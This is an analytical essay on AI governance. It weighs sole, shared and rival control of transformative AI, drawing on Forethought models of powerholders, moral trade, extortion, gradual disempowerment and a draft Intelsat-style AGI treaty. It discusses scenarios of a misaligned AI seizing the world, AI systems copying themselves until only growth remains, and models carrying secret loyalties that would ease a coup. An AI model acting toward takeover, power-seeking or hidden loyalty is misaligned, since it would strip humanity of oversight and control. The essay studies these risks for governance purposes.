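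If output were a hundred times today's, either of these percentages could end extreme poverty, though neither would make everyone rich. A rate of 0.26% would provide about $3,600 a year for every person, more than three times the World Bank's extreme poverty line. The American rate would provide about $1,400.

It is less certain that states would keep giving the same share. The donors' aid fell in 2025 even though their economies grew by 1.7%, so a lack of money alone does not explain the drop. The OECD's *ODA projections for 2026 and the near-term* (2026) forecasts that the share, on a slightly different measure, will fall from 0.25% in 2025 to 0.21% by 2028. Aid for malaria control could fall by almost 60% between 2024 and 2026.

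Donors also have interests of their own. In 2025 they and the European Union's institutions gave more to Ukraine than to all the least developed countries combined. There are good humanitarian reasons to help Ukraine, but helping it also serves Europe's security, and a state with unchallenged power would not need to give aid for the sake of its security. Aid is an imperfect measure, since it includes money spent on refugees inside donor countries and leaves out benefits from trade and migration. Even so, the aid record gives little support to a high value of *d*.

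Average welfare (*v*) could stay fairly high even under a selfish controller, because prosperity would be cheap to provide. If *b* is 0.55 and *v* is 0.6, *Q* is 0.82. But prosperity does not give people a say in how they live, so anyone who counts freedom as part of welfare will choose a lower *v*. Abundance also makes it easier for the controller to be cruel, which could push *v* below zero.

### A future dominated by the Chinese Communist Party

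If the United States loses, China is the most likely winner, so estimates of *b* depend partly on how the Chinese Communist Party would use unchecked power. Some people who favour an American lead tentatively accept that average welfare under the Party could be fairly high. The Party censors speech and watches its citizens partly because it fears losing power. If everyone knew that nobody could overthrow the Party, it might tolerate critics and use force only against violence. AI could also make central planning work much better, and would probably prevent a disaster like Mao's Great Leap Forward, an economic campaign that led to one of history's deadliest famines.

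The Chinese Communist Party's persecution of Uyghurs and Tibetans is evidence of how it treats people who are in its way, even though these groups would be too small a part of a vast future population to affect average welfare much. Authoritarian regimes have not usually relaxed once they were secure, so there is less reason to expect a regime with AI to do so.

Those who still prefer an American lead mostly appeal to moral progress. They argue that open societies are better at questioning accepted values, and that concern for women, minorities and animals has often spread from the West. A Chinese-led world might be pleasant but stop improving. Taiwan shares much of China's culture and is a liberal democracy, which suggests that the obstacle to moral progress is the Party's system of government. The scale for *Q* leaves out much of this advantage, however, because any benevolent outcome already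 scores 1. Someone who thinks the best possible future is vastly better than a merely benevolent one would need a longer scale, on which the choice of winner would matter more.

Critics reply that Western ideas can be dangerous too. The belief that some people deserve eternal punishment has deep roots in Western religion, while the Party is secular. Western democracy also might not survive the arrival of advanced AI, in which case its present virtues would be poor evidence about the future. Some of these critics slightly prefer a Chinese-led future to a Western-led one, though they consider both very risky. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* describes the Party as pragmatic since Mao and far from truly fanatical, but hostile to democratic principles and determined to enforce conformity.

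These arguments support giving China a lower *b* than the United States, but not a value close to zero. They also suggest that the difference would shrink quickly if American democracy failed.

### Is a human takeover worse than an AI takeover?

In Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, Tom Davidson argues that it is plausible that a person who used AI to seize the world would be a worse ruler than a misaligned AI. Evolution often rewarded humans for selfishness and cruelty, whereas developers reward AI for being honest and helpful, and can monitor it much more closely than a society can monitor its members. He therefore expects the average AI to live up to human moral standards better than the average human does.

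But neither an average human nor an average AI would seize the world. If an AI did, its developers' alignment methods would have failed badly. Davidson suggests that they might still have given the AI decent goals, and failed only to make it unwilling to take power to pursue them. A human who seized power would probably be unusually narcissistic and ruthless, and might want revenge or enjoy cruelty. An AI is less likely to have such motives. It would also be less likely to make a disastrous mistake, although a human ruler could follow an AI's advice.

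Davidson leans towards thinking an AI takeover would be less bad than a human one, but sees serious objections. One is that developers increasingly train AI on automated tasks that reward results, which may produce drives that have nothing to do with kindness. Another is that a human ruler whose power was secure would have less reason to mistreat people.

Replies to *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* on LessWrong are divided. Some readers think that whether a human takeover would be worse depends on how hard alignment is. Even an AI that seizes power may have fairly good values if alignment is easy, but if it is hard, the AI could have almost any goal despite behaving well in training, and many goals would lead to human extinction.

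Another objection is that almost no competent human wants humanity to die out. One reader replies that nobody has ever had enough power to test this. Conquerors needed followers, so they had practical reasons to treat some people well, but a dictator who could replace everyone with more agreeable machines might do so. The counterargument is that most human desires involve other people, even if only the desire to be loved or feared, so a dictator would probably want people to exist, and as long as people exist, their situation could improve.

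Readers also disagree about how far a dictator's cruelty would extend. One suggests that tyrants care mainly about what happens near them, so they might leave most of a civilisation spread across many galaxies in peace. Another expects a power-hungry ruler to claim all the matter within reach, leaving no room for anyone else. Which view is right matters a great deal for the long-term future, but has little effect on the welfare of people alive today, who would all live close to the dictator.

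If Davidson is right, some AI takeovers should score higher than some human ones, instead of the zero the formula gives them. Aligning AI would then be less valuable if it mainly helped a would-be dictator. But he compares AI takeover with a person or small group seizing power, which is a reason to lower *u* and *v* for a state that has suffered a coup, but not *d*, which describes a state that is still accountable.

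### Outcomes worse than extinction

The worst rulers might want some people to suffer. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* presents a survey about such desires among people in the United States, the United Kingdom, China, Turkey, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. Participants rated, on a seven-point scale, how much they agreed with statements such as "If hell didn't exist, or if it stopped existing, we should create it", where the stated purpose was to punish all evil people with extreme suffering forever. They also answered how long the most evil people should suffer unbearable pain, and what share of humanity deserves such pain forever.

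Because people often answer abstract questions carelessly, the main results include only participants who answered consistently. They had to agree with creating hell, choose "Forever" as the duration and say at least 1% of humanity deserved this fate. Between 11% and 14% did so in the United States, the United Kingdom and Pakistan, and between 19% and 25% in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey. Two similar statements, about having or personally creating a system of eternal punishment, produced somewhat lower figures.

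The researchers surveyed 3,082 adults but kept only 1,084. They excluded people who failed attention checks, admitted to answering dishonestly or gave an impossible age. They also excluded people whose answers implied that well over 100% of humanity deserved either eternal pain or an extremely happy life. A stricter sample of 748 gave similar but slightly milder results.

Even the answers that passed the checks contained many inconsistencies. In Pakistan, where only 13% of participants passed, 51% agreed with creating hell, but only 25% also chose "Forever", and 10.5% met all three conditions. All the participants came from online panels that do not represent their countries, and some may have hurried through the questions to earn more per hour. Translation may also have changed the meaning. The differences between countries are therefore much less reliable than the general finding that a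 sizeable minority endorses the idea, and they are a weak basis for preferring an American winner to a Chinese one.

Agreeing with a survey statement is also very different from building a hell. Most believers would regard building one as blasphemy, since Christianity and Islam reserve such judgement for God. But a ruler with superintelligent AI might only need to give an order, and people who seize power may be crueller than average. Support for creating hell had a modest correlation of 0.25 with a measure of sadism, and correlations of 0.26 to 0.37 with several signs of fanaticism.

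Even a small chance of such a ruler can greatly change the result. Suppose a controller that isn't benevolent usually leaves the world at 0.5 but has a 2% chance of producing an outcome scored at −50. Then *v* is 0.98 × 0.5 − 0.02 × 50 = −0.51. With *b* at 0.55, *Q* falls from 0.78 to 0.32. If the risk of a very bad outcome is 1–10%, as *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages* claims, and every other outcome scores 1, the bad outcome cancels the good ones if it scores −99 at a 1% risk or −9 at a 10% risk. Whether any outcome could be that bad is partly an ethical question. People who think extreme suffering can outweigh almost any amount of happiness will use much lower scores than people who weigh the two equally.

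The controller's motives matter as well as its power. According to one comment in the LessWrong discussion of *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, a "pure conqueror" has no reason to torture anybody forever and might be willing to compromise or reconsider. Fanatics and sadists might be unwilling to do either. Aligning AI with the wishes of such operators would not help, because the AI would do what they wanted. Having the AI follow the wishes they would have after careful reflection might not help either, since many fanatics would want reflection to make them more devout.

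## If catastrophe is avoided, does sharing power lead to a better world?

A well-meaning ruler can still have the wrong values, and if that ruler had sole control, nobody else could pursue better ones. Several powers with different values could bargain, and might do better together than any of them would alone. But they could also threaten each other, or compete until none of them gets what it wants. *Q* leaves out much of the possible gain, which shows up only on a longer scale where 1 is the best feasible future.

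### Why a very good future is hard to reach

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) starts from the premise that very good futures are a narrow target, which humanity will probably hit only if somebody is aiming for it. A civilisation could be rich and peaceful and still lose most of the value it might have had, for instance by creating vast numbers of digital minds that serve willingly but have bad lives.

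The essay argues that people are unlikely to converge on the same goals. People today agree on the value of health and wealth partly because these help with almost any goal. Once technology has supplied them, even small differences in values will matter more, and a person who values pleasure will favour an increasingly different life from a person who values getting what they want. AI advisers could correct errors of fact and logic, but people might not ask for moral advice or follow it. Greater wealth may not make people much more generous either. Billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would earn about $800 billion a year at 5%, and they give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that income.

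The value of sharing power depends heavily on whether reflection would lead nearly everybody to the right values and make them act on those values. If it would, even a world dictator could bring about an excellent future, and sharing power would add little. Many readers of the essay's early drafts believed that it would, which surprised Forethought. Forethought replies that if moral truths exist independently of what anyone thinks, they would probably strike most people as strange, and people might ignore them or avoid learning them. If no such truths exist, nothing would lead people with different intuitions to exactly the same conclusions. Even two utilitarians could disagree about which experiences are best and which kinds of mind should have them.

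This argument gives more reason to doubt exact moral agreement than rough agreement, so it depends on only a narrow range of futures having most of the possible value. Anyone who thinks a free and prosperous world would already have most of that value can worry much less about moral disagreement and about who is in charge.

*Convergence and Compromise* argues that the most likely route to a very good future is for a minority to come to hold the right values and bargain with everyone else. William MacAskill, a philosopher at Forethought, once estimated that if humanity survives, the expected value of the future is less than 1% of what it could be. He has since raised his estimate to 5–10% because of arguments like this one.

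### Trade between people who disagree

In a moral trade, at least one side makes the exchange to improve the world by its own standards. Suppose most people want an ordinary utopia close to home, while a minority wants to create as much happiness as the universe allows. The majority could take the Milky Way and the minority could take the other reachable galaxies, and both would get nearly everything they wanted.

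Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, applies this idea to a race for AI between deep ecologists, who want to preserve wild ecosystems, and animal welfarists, who want to end the suffering in them. Each side has a 50% chance of winning, and scores 100 if it wins and 0 if it loses, so its expected score is 50. The welfarists could settle for removing the animals the ecologists care about least, such as many of the insects, and leave the big, majestic ones. Each side might then be guaranteed a score of 60. Tomasik acknowledges that the terms of such a bargain depend on power, so a group that had no chance of winning can expect little from it, however good its values. Most of the world's countries would be in that position if two great powers made a deal.

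Trade also explains why concentrating power can be a bad gamble even when a ruler is as likely as anyone else to have good values. Suppose 10% of people have good values. With one ruler, there is a 10% chance that someone with good values holds all the power and a 90% chance that no such person holds any. With a million powerholders (people whose values have real influence on the future), those with good values will almost certainly hold about 10% of the power. Their average share is the same in both cases, but it varies more with one ruler.

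Whether this variability does harm depends on how value rises with the share of power held by people with good values. If they can make the easiest and most important improvements first, returns diminish, and the first tenth of the power is worth much more than the last. For example, if value equals the square root of the share, expected value is 0.10 with one ruler, 0.14 with two, 0.25 with ten and 0.32 with a million. If value is proportional to the share, expected value is 0.10 in every case.

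Increasing returns make it attractive to gamble on getting everything. Tomasik imagines someone who thinks the value of a happy brain grows with the square of its size. This person would prefer a 50% chance of all the matter in the reachable universe to a guarantee of half, because half would be worth only a quarter as much. Tomasik thinks such people are rare. A more serious problem for sharing power is that returns to cruelty may diminish too. If a sadist can do most of the harm they want with a small share of the power, spreading power widely makes some of that harm nearly certain.

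### How many people need power?

Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* tries to estimate the best number of powerholders. Its model has three types of people. "Bodhisattvas", named after the Buddhist figures who seek enlightenment for everyone's sake, have the right values and want to use as much of the universe as possible to promote them. "Rivals" want the same resources for incompatible ends, such as making copies of themselves. "Easygoers" are happy with a utopia in the Milky Way and care little about the rest. They therefore leave distant resources to the other two types, who divide them equally per person. The share of possible value achieved is

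**B / (B + R)**

where *B* is the number of bodhisattvas and *R* the number of rivals. It is zero if there are no bodhisattvas. If each of *N* powerholders independently has a probability *p* of being a bodhisattva and *q* of being a rival, the average result is

**p/(p + q) × [1 − (1 − p − q)ᴺ]**

The bracketed term is the chance that at least one bodhisattva or rival is present. It is close to zero when there are few powerholders, and each extra person is another chance of including a bodhisattva. Once there are many powerholders, the term is close to 1, and extra people bring in bodhisattvas and rivals in the same proportions as before. The average then stays at *p*/(*p* + *q*), and adding powerholders only makes the actual result more likely to be near it.

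Forethought then adds "destroyers", who would ruin everything if they could or are reckless enough to risk it. A destroyer might start a wasteful race to grab the universe or trigger a physical process that destroys it. A single destroyer reduces the value to zero. The table gives the average share of possible value when bodhisattvas and rivals each make up one person in 10,000.

| Powerholders | No destroyers | One destroyer per 100,000 people |
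|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 100 | 1% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 9% | 9% |
| 10,000 | 43% | 39% |
| 100,000 | 50% | 18% |
| 1,000,000 | 50% | almost 0% |

With these rates of destroyers, bodhisattvas and rivals, the best number of powerholders is about 15,000, but nobody knows the real rates. For bodhisattvas, Forethought multiplies three guesses: 0.1–50% of people are committed enough to doing good, 10–50% of those would reflect in the right way, and 1–100% of those begin with the right intuitions. The result ranges from one person in four to one in a million. Because this range is so wide, each tenfold increase in powerholders brings a roughly similar gain, up to about a million. For destroyers, a "wild guess" of between one in 10,000 and one in 100 million lowers the best number to about 10,000. The overall estimate is therefore 10,000 to 1,000,000 powerholders.

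Some benefits of sharing power require far fewer people. A lone dictator might hear only from flatterers and obedient AI, while ten to a hundred equals could challenge one another's values if they kept talking. A larger group, up to about 10,000, is more likely to include someone who will develop a rare moral idea that the others would accept once they understood it.

Forethought has little confidence in the exact range, and its best guess is that the true optimum is higher. The model leaves out the unfairness of concentrated power and the tendency of the wrong people to seize it. It also assumes that powerholders differ from each other as much as randomly chosen living people do. Members of a junta usually have a lot in common, so a hundred of them might be less diverse than ten strangers. The range also depends heavily on rivals being rare. If one person in ten is a rival and one in 10,000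 is a bodhisattva, a few dozen powerholders are enough to reach the plateau, which is only 0.1%.

Comparing sole and shared control risks counting destroyers twice. A destroyer who used AI to kill everybody would already count toward *m*, the probability of a misuse catastrophe, so counting them again in *Q* would exaggerate the danger of sharing power. Forethought thinks it rather unlikely that one person among many could do so much damage, since the others would probably see the danger coming. The low end of the table doesn't depend on destroyers, and it supports Forethought's conclusion that coups by small groups matter more than milder concentrations of power, such as growing inequality of wealth.

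### Paying for what everyone values a little

Sharing power might help even if rivals were common, because people with conflicting goals often share weaker ones. These can include moral public goods, which are things many people want to exist for moral reasons but would not pay for alone, such as an end to factory farming. In Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal for whether we get a good future*, William MacAskill, Tom Davidson and Mia Taylor imagine a million people who each own a distant galaxy. Each can fill it with simulations of themselves or with flourishing civilisations that all the owners value. Each owner values the civilisations a thousandth as much as the simulations, so without an agreement they all choose simulations of themselves.

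Suppose they agree to fund the shared good instead. Each person gives up one galaxy of the private good and gets a million galaxies of the shared one, each worth a thousandth as much. A million times a thousandth is a thousand, so everyone is a thousand times better off by their own standards. In general, if *N* people value the shared good at a fraction *m* of the private one (not the *m* for misuse), each unit a person contributes to the pool brings that person *N* × *m* instead of 1. Pooling is therefore worthwhile only if

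**N ≥ 1/m**

If *m* is a thousandth, it takes at least a thousand people. A single ruler with the same preferences would spend everything on the private good.

A second example includes basic needs. The world has $100 trillion to spend, which either one ruler controls or 10 billion people share equally, and everyone values private projects five billion times as much as the shared good.

| Who decides | Basic needs | Private projects | Shared good |
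|---|---|---|---|
| One ruler | $400 | almost $100 trillion | $0 |
| 10 billion people, uncoordinated | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 |
| 10 billion people, coordinated | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion |

If everyone's welfare counts equally, the second row is already much better than the first, because 10 billion people can meet their needs instead of only one. But spreading wealth does nothing for the shared good unless people can also act together.

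Acting together is difficult because each person does best if everyone else pays. Voluntary contracts do not easily solve this. In one that Forethought models, people promise to contribute $1 if at least 90% of the others sign. With a thousand people who value a dollar spent on the shared good at 1% of a dollar spent on themselves, the contract succeeds about 33% of the time. With 100 million people who value it at 0.001%, the contract almost never succeeds, even though success would give each signer $900 of value for $1. Requiring every signature removes the incentive to free-ride, but allows one eccentric to block the contract. People might even use future technology to stop themselves caring about the good, so that nobody would ask them to pay. Forethought therefore prefers widely shared power under a government that can collect taxes, and warns against a world of millions of independent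 communities.

The case for sharing power depends on what people want. If people give a fixed share of their income to moral causes regardless of what those causes can achieve, as people today more or less do, then neither coordination nor the number of powerholders changes the total given. Private wants may also have a limit. Suppose there are 2,000 units of resources, and each person wants one unit for private use before caring about anything else. One ruler would keep one unit and spend 1,999 on the shared good, while a thousand people would keep a thousand and spend the other thousand. The ruler funds more of the shared good, but by an impartial standard, satisfying a thousand people's private wants is also valuable. With some more gradual forms of diminishing returns, many coordinated people spend the most on shared goods, a dictator spends less, and many uncoordinated people spend the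 least.

The shared goal could also be worthless or cruel. For example, people might pool their resources to punish wrongdoers excessively. This is plausible, since many people in six countries endorsed eternal punishment in the survey in *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*. Forethought doubts that such cases would outweigh the benefits, because most people's values do not directly oppose each other.

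Even a dictator might fund shared goods because of an idea called evidential cooperation in large worlds. In a large enough universe, many distant civilisations may contain people who make decisions in much the same way as the dictator. A dictator who chose a good they all valued could take that choice as evidence that the others would choose it too, and so expect far more of it to exist. If a dictator reasoned this way, there would be much less need to share power on Earth. But the argument relies on a disputed theory of rational choice that the dictator would have to accept.

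### From people to states

The models' results depend on the number of powerholders, and two states can have fewer powerholders than one. According to 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, almost six billion people live in countries without free and fair elections, and just over two billion live in electoral democracies. In the version of the diversity model without destroyers, if two dictators shared control of transformative AI and nobody else had any influence, they would achieve 0.02% of the possible value on average, compared with 0.01% for one dictator. A single democracy with 100,000 powerholders would achieve 50%.

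Actual autocrats rely on parties and officials whose values also affect decisions, at least until AI can replace them. A democracy can have millions of voters but few powerholders if a handful of officials and company directors decide what its AI does. The outcome depends on how many people keep real influence after transformative AI arrives, which is hard to infer from a country's constitution.

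Adding a second democracy barely changes the average in the diversity model, because the first already has enough people. The second mainly serves as insurance against the first becoming a dictatorship. Suppose a democracy has a 70% chance of remaining accountable, and achieves 0.5 of the possible value if it does and nothing if it becomes a dictatorship. Sole control by that democracy is worth 0.35. If two such democracies split the world's resources equally, and their chances of remaining accountable are independent, there is a 91% chance that at least one does. If any dictator who takes over is an easygoer who will trade away distant resources, a single surviving democracy can still achieve 0.5, and the expected value is about 0.46. If the dictator instead keeps half of everything and wastes it, the expected value is 0.35, the same as under sole control, so the whole gain comes from trade.

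The gains from pooling also come mostly from within states. When two governments bargain as single units, *N* is 2, so they will fund a shared good only if each values it at least half as much as its own projects. If each state's citizens already pool their resources through taxes, an agreement with an equally large second state at most doubles the benefit. The figures for a million people are therefore not an argument for a two-power world.

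Citizens may also prefer to pool their resources for their own country. Forethought gives the example of a nationalist who values a dollar spent on the nation's good at a hundredth of a dollar spent on a private project, and a dollar spent on a good that everyone shares at a ten-thousandth. Pooling with a billion compatriots makes each contribution worth 10 million times as much to the nationalist as private spending, while pooling with all 10 billion people on Earth makes it worth only 1 million times as much, so the nationalist prefers to fund the national good. A democracy with sole control could therefore fund public goods very well and still do little for foreigners, and two rival democracies could each do the same. Even if the United States and China were both fully democratic, nearly four fifths of the world's people would have no vote in either.

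Rival states have no common government that can tax them, so they are like the uncoordinated people in Forethought's second example. A joint project could do better if its members had to contribute to goods that benefit everyone, whatever its voting rules. But a joint project between two autocracies might still have fewer powerholders than a single democracy.

### When bargaining turns into extortion

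Bargaining can make the world worse as well as better. Suppose Bob cares about animals and Alice does not. Alice can threaten to mistreat many animals unless Bob gives her some of his resources. If he refuses and she carries out the threat, the animals suffer. If he agrees, she uses the resources for things he considers worthless. Bob would see both outcomes as worse than if Alice had never had any power.

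Even a few threats, if carried out, could cancel the gains from trade. In the square-root example, spreading power from one ruler to a million raises expected value from 0.10 to 0.32. Suppose threats consume 1% of all resources. The gain disappears if using everything for harm would be more than about 22 times as bad as using everything well would be good. Many people who give special weight to extreme suffering would accept a ratio like that.

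*Convergence and Compromise* reaches a similar conclusion by comparing several kinds of moral view. If people carry out threats on even a modest scale, trade makes a very good future likely only on the kind of view where goodness has an upper limit, good things can make up for bad ones, and bad things do not count for much more than good ones. If something prevents the threats, the outlook is good on every view with an upper limit. It remains poor on views where value grows in proportion to resources, because groups with such views usually have less to gain from trading with each other.

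The risk of extortion is one of the better arguments for sole control, because a state with no equals has nobody to fear and can outlaw extortion among its own people. It could still take what it wanted from weaker countries, with or without threats. Rival states already threaten each other with nuclear weapons, and no court can stop them. A treaty might help, but Forethought is unsure whether a system that reliably prevented such threats would be stable and acceptable to everyone. Decent people may be less willing to make threats, so they could lose most of their resources to those who do, even if nobody ever carried out a threat.

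There is little public research on how common extortion would be, partly because writing about it might give people ideas. Forethought says it has not looked into the question deeply. Any discount to the value of shared power to account for threats is therefore close to a guess, though people who prioritize avoiding terrible outcomes should make it large.

### Competition that leaves people behind

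People could lose their influence over the future without a coup or a threat. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies and states have served people largely because they needed people to function. About 60% of American output pays for labour, and consumers account for about 70% of spending. If AI replaces workers, taxpayers, soldiers and officials, companies and governments will have less reason to do what people want. States that live on oil revenue are a mild precedent, since rulers who do not depend on taxes can more easily ignore the public.

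Institutions as a whole might drift away from human interests even if each AI system does what its operator asks, so the loss belongs in *Q* and not in *a*. In the milder version, people remain rich but have little say in how the world develops. In the extreme version, AI-run industries outbid them for land and energy until people can no longer afford to live. The survival term doesn't cover this extreme version, so it has to be counted as a very low *v*, the average welfare when control is not benevolent.

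Competition between states used to benefit people in part, because a government that wanted a productive workforce and a motivated army had reason to educate its population and extend political rights. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to reverse this. A country that insisted on human decisions in defence, industry and regulation might fall behind one that handed those decisions to machines. The most powerful economies could end up in the countries whose people have the least power. A government could not prevent this by protecting its own citizens' influence, because doing so would weaken the country. This is a strong reason to expect a lower *Q* under long-lasting rivalry, even without a war.

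The *Transcript of Beren Millidge’s Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop* describes a more extreme version, in which AI systems might copy themselves so quickly that competition among them removes every value except growth, including the values their developers gave them. Starting with a million powerholders would not prevent this, because their different values would not last. Competitors who all regret a wasteful race can agree to stop it, but a competitor that wants growth for its own sake would gain nothing from such an agreement.

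*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises accounts of gradual disempowerment and points out that they assume AI will keep improving without interruption while people lose influence. This assumption matters because people might have time to regain control if badly run institutions could no longer support rapid progress. So far there has been little sign of an interruption, and AI that already worked well could keep displacing people even if it stopped improving.

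Sole control would remove the military pressure to replace people with AI, but other incentives would remain. AI administrators would still be cheaper and faster than human ones, and companies inside the state would still compete to automate. The state could restrain them, but it would also have lost one of its main reasons for needing a healthy, educated and loyal population.

Redistributing the income from AI would keep people fed whether one state controlled it or several did. But Kulveit and colleagues warn that it would also make citizens dependent on a state that no longer depended on them. States that shared control could agree to keep people in charge of certain decisions, which would ease the pressure on all of them to hand those decisions to AI. Inspectors might find this harder to check than a limit on chips, because an official who approves whatever the AI recommends looks much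 like one who actually decides.

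## Can several states share control of a single AI project?

A joint project could end the race to build transformative AI while letting several governments check what the AI does. Under rival control the race continues, under sole control other governments lose those checks, and a halt postpones the decision. But a joint project also puts the most capable AI in one organisation, so much depends on who can vote, who has access to the computers and what happens when a member cheats.

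### One Western project or several?

To share control of a single AI project, governments would have to merge the work of companies that now run separate projects. Such a merger has drawbacks even when all the companies come from the same side. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) examines a merger of Western developers, who would work closely with the American government.

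Merging Western developers into one project would reduce racing between them, though perhaps not by much. Teams inside the project could still compete, and regulation could slow separate companies down without a merger. Competition also gives companies a reason to publish safety research, if only to look responsible.

The effect on the race with China could be good or bad. Pooling Western chips would speed up American development, and a longer lead would leave more time to slow down later. However, China might pool its own resources in response, or try to hold the United States back by blockading Taiwan. A very large project might also be bureaucratic and less inventive. And a government that had justified the merger by citing the need to beat China would find it awkward to pause at the crucial moment.

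A single project could use the government's best defences, but attacks on it would probably come earlier and be more serious. Forethought thinks a single project is more likely to keep model weights away from criminals and weaker states than from China, which has the resources and the strongest motive to steal them.

The clearest drawback of a single project is that it concentrates power. A project with no Western competitor has little reason to sell its best models, so everyone else might have to use much weaker AI. Fewer outside experts would be able to spot a secret loyalty in a model, which would make a coup easier. The government could require the project to license its models widely and forbid it to lobby politicians, but it could later drop those rules, whereas a company with competitors has to sell good products to survive.

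Forethought's best guess is that centralizing is probably net bad because of this concentration of power, though it stresses how uncertain it is. Its researchers put the risk of catastrophe from misalignment below 10%, which is lower than many estimates. A reader who puts it at 50% has more reason to favor a merger, if merging would slow the race. The researchers also think that whether either arrangement is done well or badly matters more than the number of projects. A good single project might only train and test models, and leave private companies to adapt and sell them. A good version with several projects might require a central body to approve any attempt to train a much more capable model.

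### Why involve several governments?

A purely American merger does nothing about Forethought's main worry, but a multinational one might. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) describes what could happen even if alignment works. The first project to build AGI must decide who has the final say when the AI's written principles are unclear, and the obvious choice is its own governing board. If the AI then improves very quickly, the board will control systems that could automate almost the whole economy, raise an army and stop anybody else from catching up. The board would be a world government in practice, though nobody had set it up as one, and it would give the power back only if it chose to.

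The essay argues that this is likely enough to plan for, not that it will happen. It draws several tentative conclusions about who should run the first project. Governments should run it rather than companies, because company boards weren't designed to hold political power. Several governments should share control, so that the others can resist if one turns authoritarian. Their agreement should be temporary, since people could design a better one later with the AI's help. It should also fix each country's share of the votes in advance, because otherwise a country might win control by adding citizens, whether biological or digital.

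The essay prefers a coalition of democracies to a world democracy, partly because the United States would probably refuse to join one and might then go ahead alone. Extending influence from one ruler to 100 million represented people is a 100-million-fold increase, while extending it from a large coalition to all of humanity is only about a tenfold increase. The essay also cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of respondents approved of government by a strong leader or the military, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join the coalition.

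The argument from numbers fits the diversity model, in which extra powerholders eventually add little to the average, but it is a poor guide to how a coalition would treat the people it leaves out. A project representing a tenth of humanity may include nearly every moral view and still serve only that tenth's interests.

### A design modelled on Intelsat

William MacAskill gives an unusually concrete plan, with a draft treaty, in Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*. He models the project on Intelsat, the satellite organisation that the United States and its partners founded in 1964. Nine countries would found the AI project: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, and four that are essential to making advanced chips (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany). Other countries could buy in later, including China and Taiwan (as Chinese Taipei).

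Members would promise not to train any model using more than 10²⁷ arithmetic operations without the project's approval. The project would hire one or more companies to do the work, and divide its equity as follows:

| Holder | Share of equity |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| The eight other founders together | 15% |
| All countries in good standing | 10% |
| Later investors, including companies | 23% |

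Votes are proportional to equity, except that companies get no votes. A simple majority settles ordinary matters. Major decisions need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders. These decisions include which company builds the AI, what limits to place on its principles, when to deploy a model or release its weights, and how to punish a member that breaks the rules.

Half of the computing power would be in the United States and half in other founding countries, and the leaders of every founding member would have kill switches. The project would also encrypt the model weights and divide them among the founders, perhaps using Shamir's Secret Sharing. In the simplest version of this method, the decryption key is the point where a straight line crosses an axis, and each member knows a different point on the line. Any two members can draw the line and find the key,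 but one member alone learns nothing about it, because lines through a single point can cross the axis anywhere. A more complicated curve can require more members to cooperate. But somebody has to unlock the weights to run the model, and whoever controls the computers it runs on might copy them.

MacAskill wants the project to have a monopoly for at least a short time, so that it can slow down during an intelligence explosion. He thinks even being able to pause for a few months at a time could be very valuable. He wants several democracies to govern it because each would fear domination by the others and insist on checks, and because few democratic leaders want to be dictators. Countries outside the project would get a share of the profits, access to some models and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty, so they would have less reason to steal the weights or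 start their own project. Outside countries that broke the rules would lose all AI-related trade.

The United States would gain money, foreign talent and priority access to scarce chips from a shared project. If it preferred to go alone, other countries could refuse to sell it chipmaking machines, or threaten to supply China instead. MacAskill admits that such threats look far-fetched today, but he expects governments to behave very differently if they believe that AGI is close and that whoever lacks it will be powerless.

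He has since become less sure that the project is desirable. He now thinks it more likely that AI's improvement of its own software will have a fairly muted effect, which makes it less likely that one project will dominate the world. He also thinks it more likely that ordinary commercial incentives will solve alignment, which makes a monopoly less necessary for safety. He worries about bureaucracy, the novelty of the arrangement, and a greater concentration of power than there would be with well-regulated private companies. He doesn't plan to take the work further, but still thinks it useful to have a detailed plan ready in case political opinion suddenly shifts.

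### Is a 52% share shared control?

The United States would have sole control over ordinary matters, since it could pass any decision by itself and block any that the other members proposed. The draft does not list the speed of training as a major decision, although the safety policy that limits that speed would need two thirds of the votes.

For a major decision, the United States would need another 14.7% of the votes. The eight other founders together have 15%, so all nine would have 67%, which is just enough. If one of the eight refused, the United States could seek votes from the later investors. To block a decision, opponents would need more than a third of all votes, or about 70% of those the United States does not hold.

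The allies' real protection is the rule about founders, which would let any four of the nine block a major decision however the shares were divided. MacAskill includes this rule in the summary of his plan, but the draft treaty requires only two thirds of the votes, so under the treaty the eight allies could not block anything by themselves.

The companies' equity could also increase the American share of votes. If the treaty counted only voting shares, and companies bought 22 of the 23 percentage points on offer, the United States would have 52 of the 78 votes. That is exactly two thirds, enough to decide everything if there were no rule about founders. Negotiators could avoid this by fixing the American share of votes at 52%, regardless of who bought the rest.

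A kill switch may be more useful than a vote, since it works even if the host government ignores the treaty. For the same reason, MacAskill doubts that the United States would accept it. An alternative is to let each founder own some of the chips and be able to destroy only those. But if the United States owned the half of the chips on its territory, the allies could not stop it from using them. The allies could then obstruct the project to some extent but would have very little power to direct it.

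The plan leaves most of humanity without a real say, as MacAskill acknowledges, because the nine founders have only about 9% of the world's people. The financial terms are more generous, since half of the 10% reserved for countries in good standing is allocated by population. If AI made the economy a hundred times larger and the project's profits were a fifth of output, that 5% of equity would bring in about $14,000 a year for every person alive. But the money would go to governments, and not all of them would pass it on. Members could also declare a country to be in bad standing and stop paying it. For people outside the coalition, the plan offers a fairly high *v* (average welfare if the controller serves itself) without making *b*, the chance of benevolent conduct, much more secure.

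### Shares for everyone, or no project at all

In Nick Bostrom's Open Global Investment proposal (2025), private companies would go on building AGI under the laws of their host country, but people, funds and governments worldwide could buy their shares. This arrangement is more familiar than a new international organisation and needs much less diplomacy. Foreigners would have a financial reason to want the leading company to succeed, and so less reason to sabotage it.

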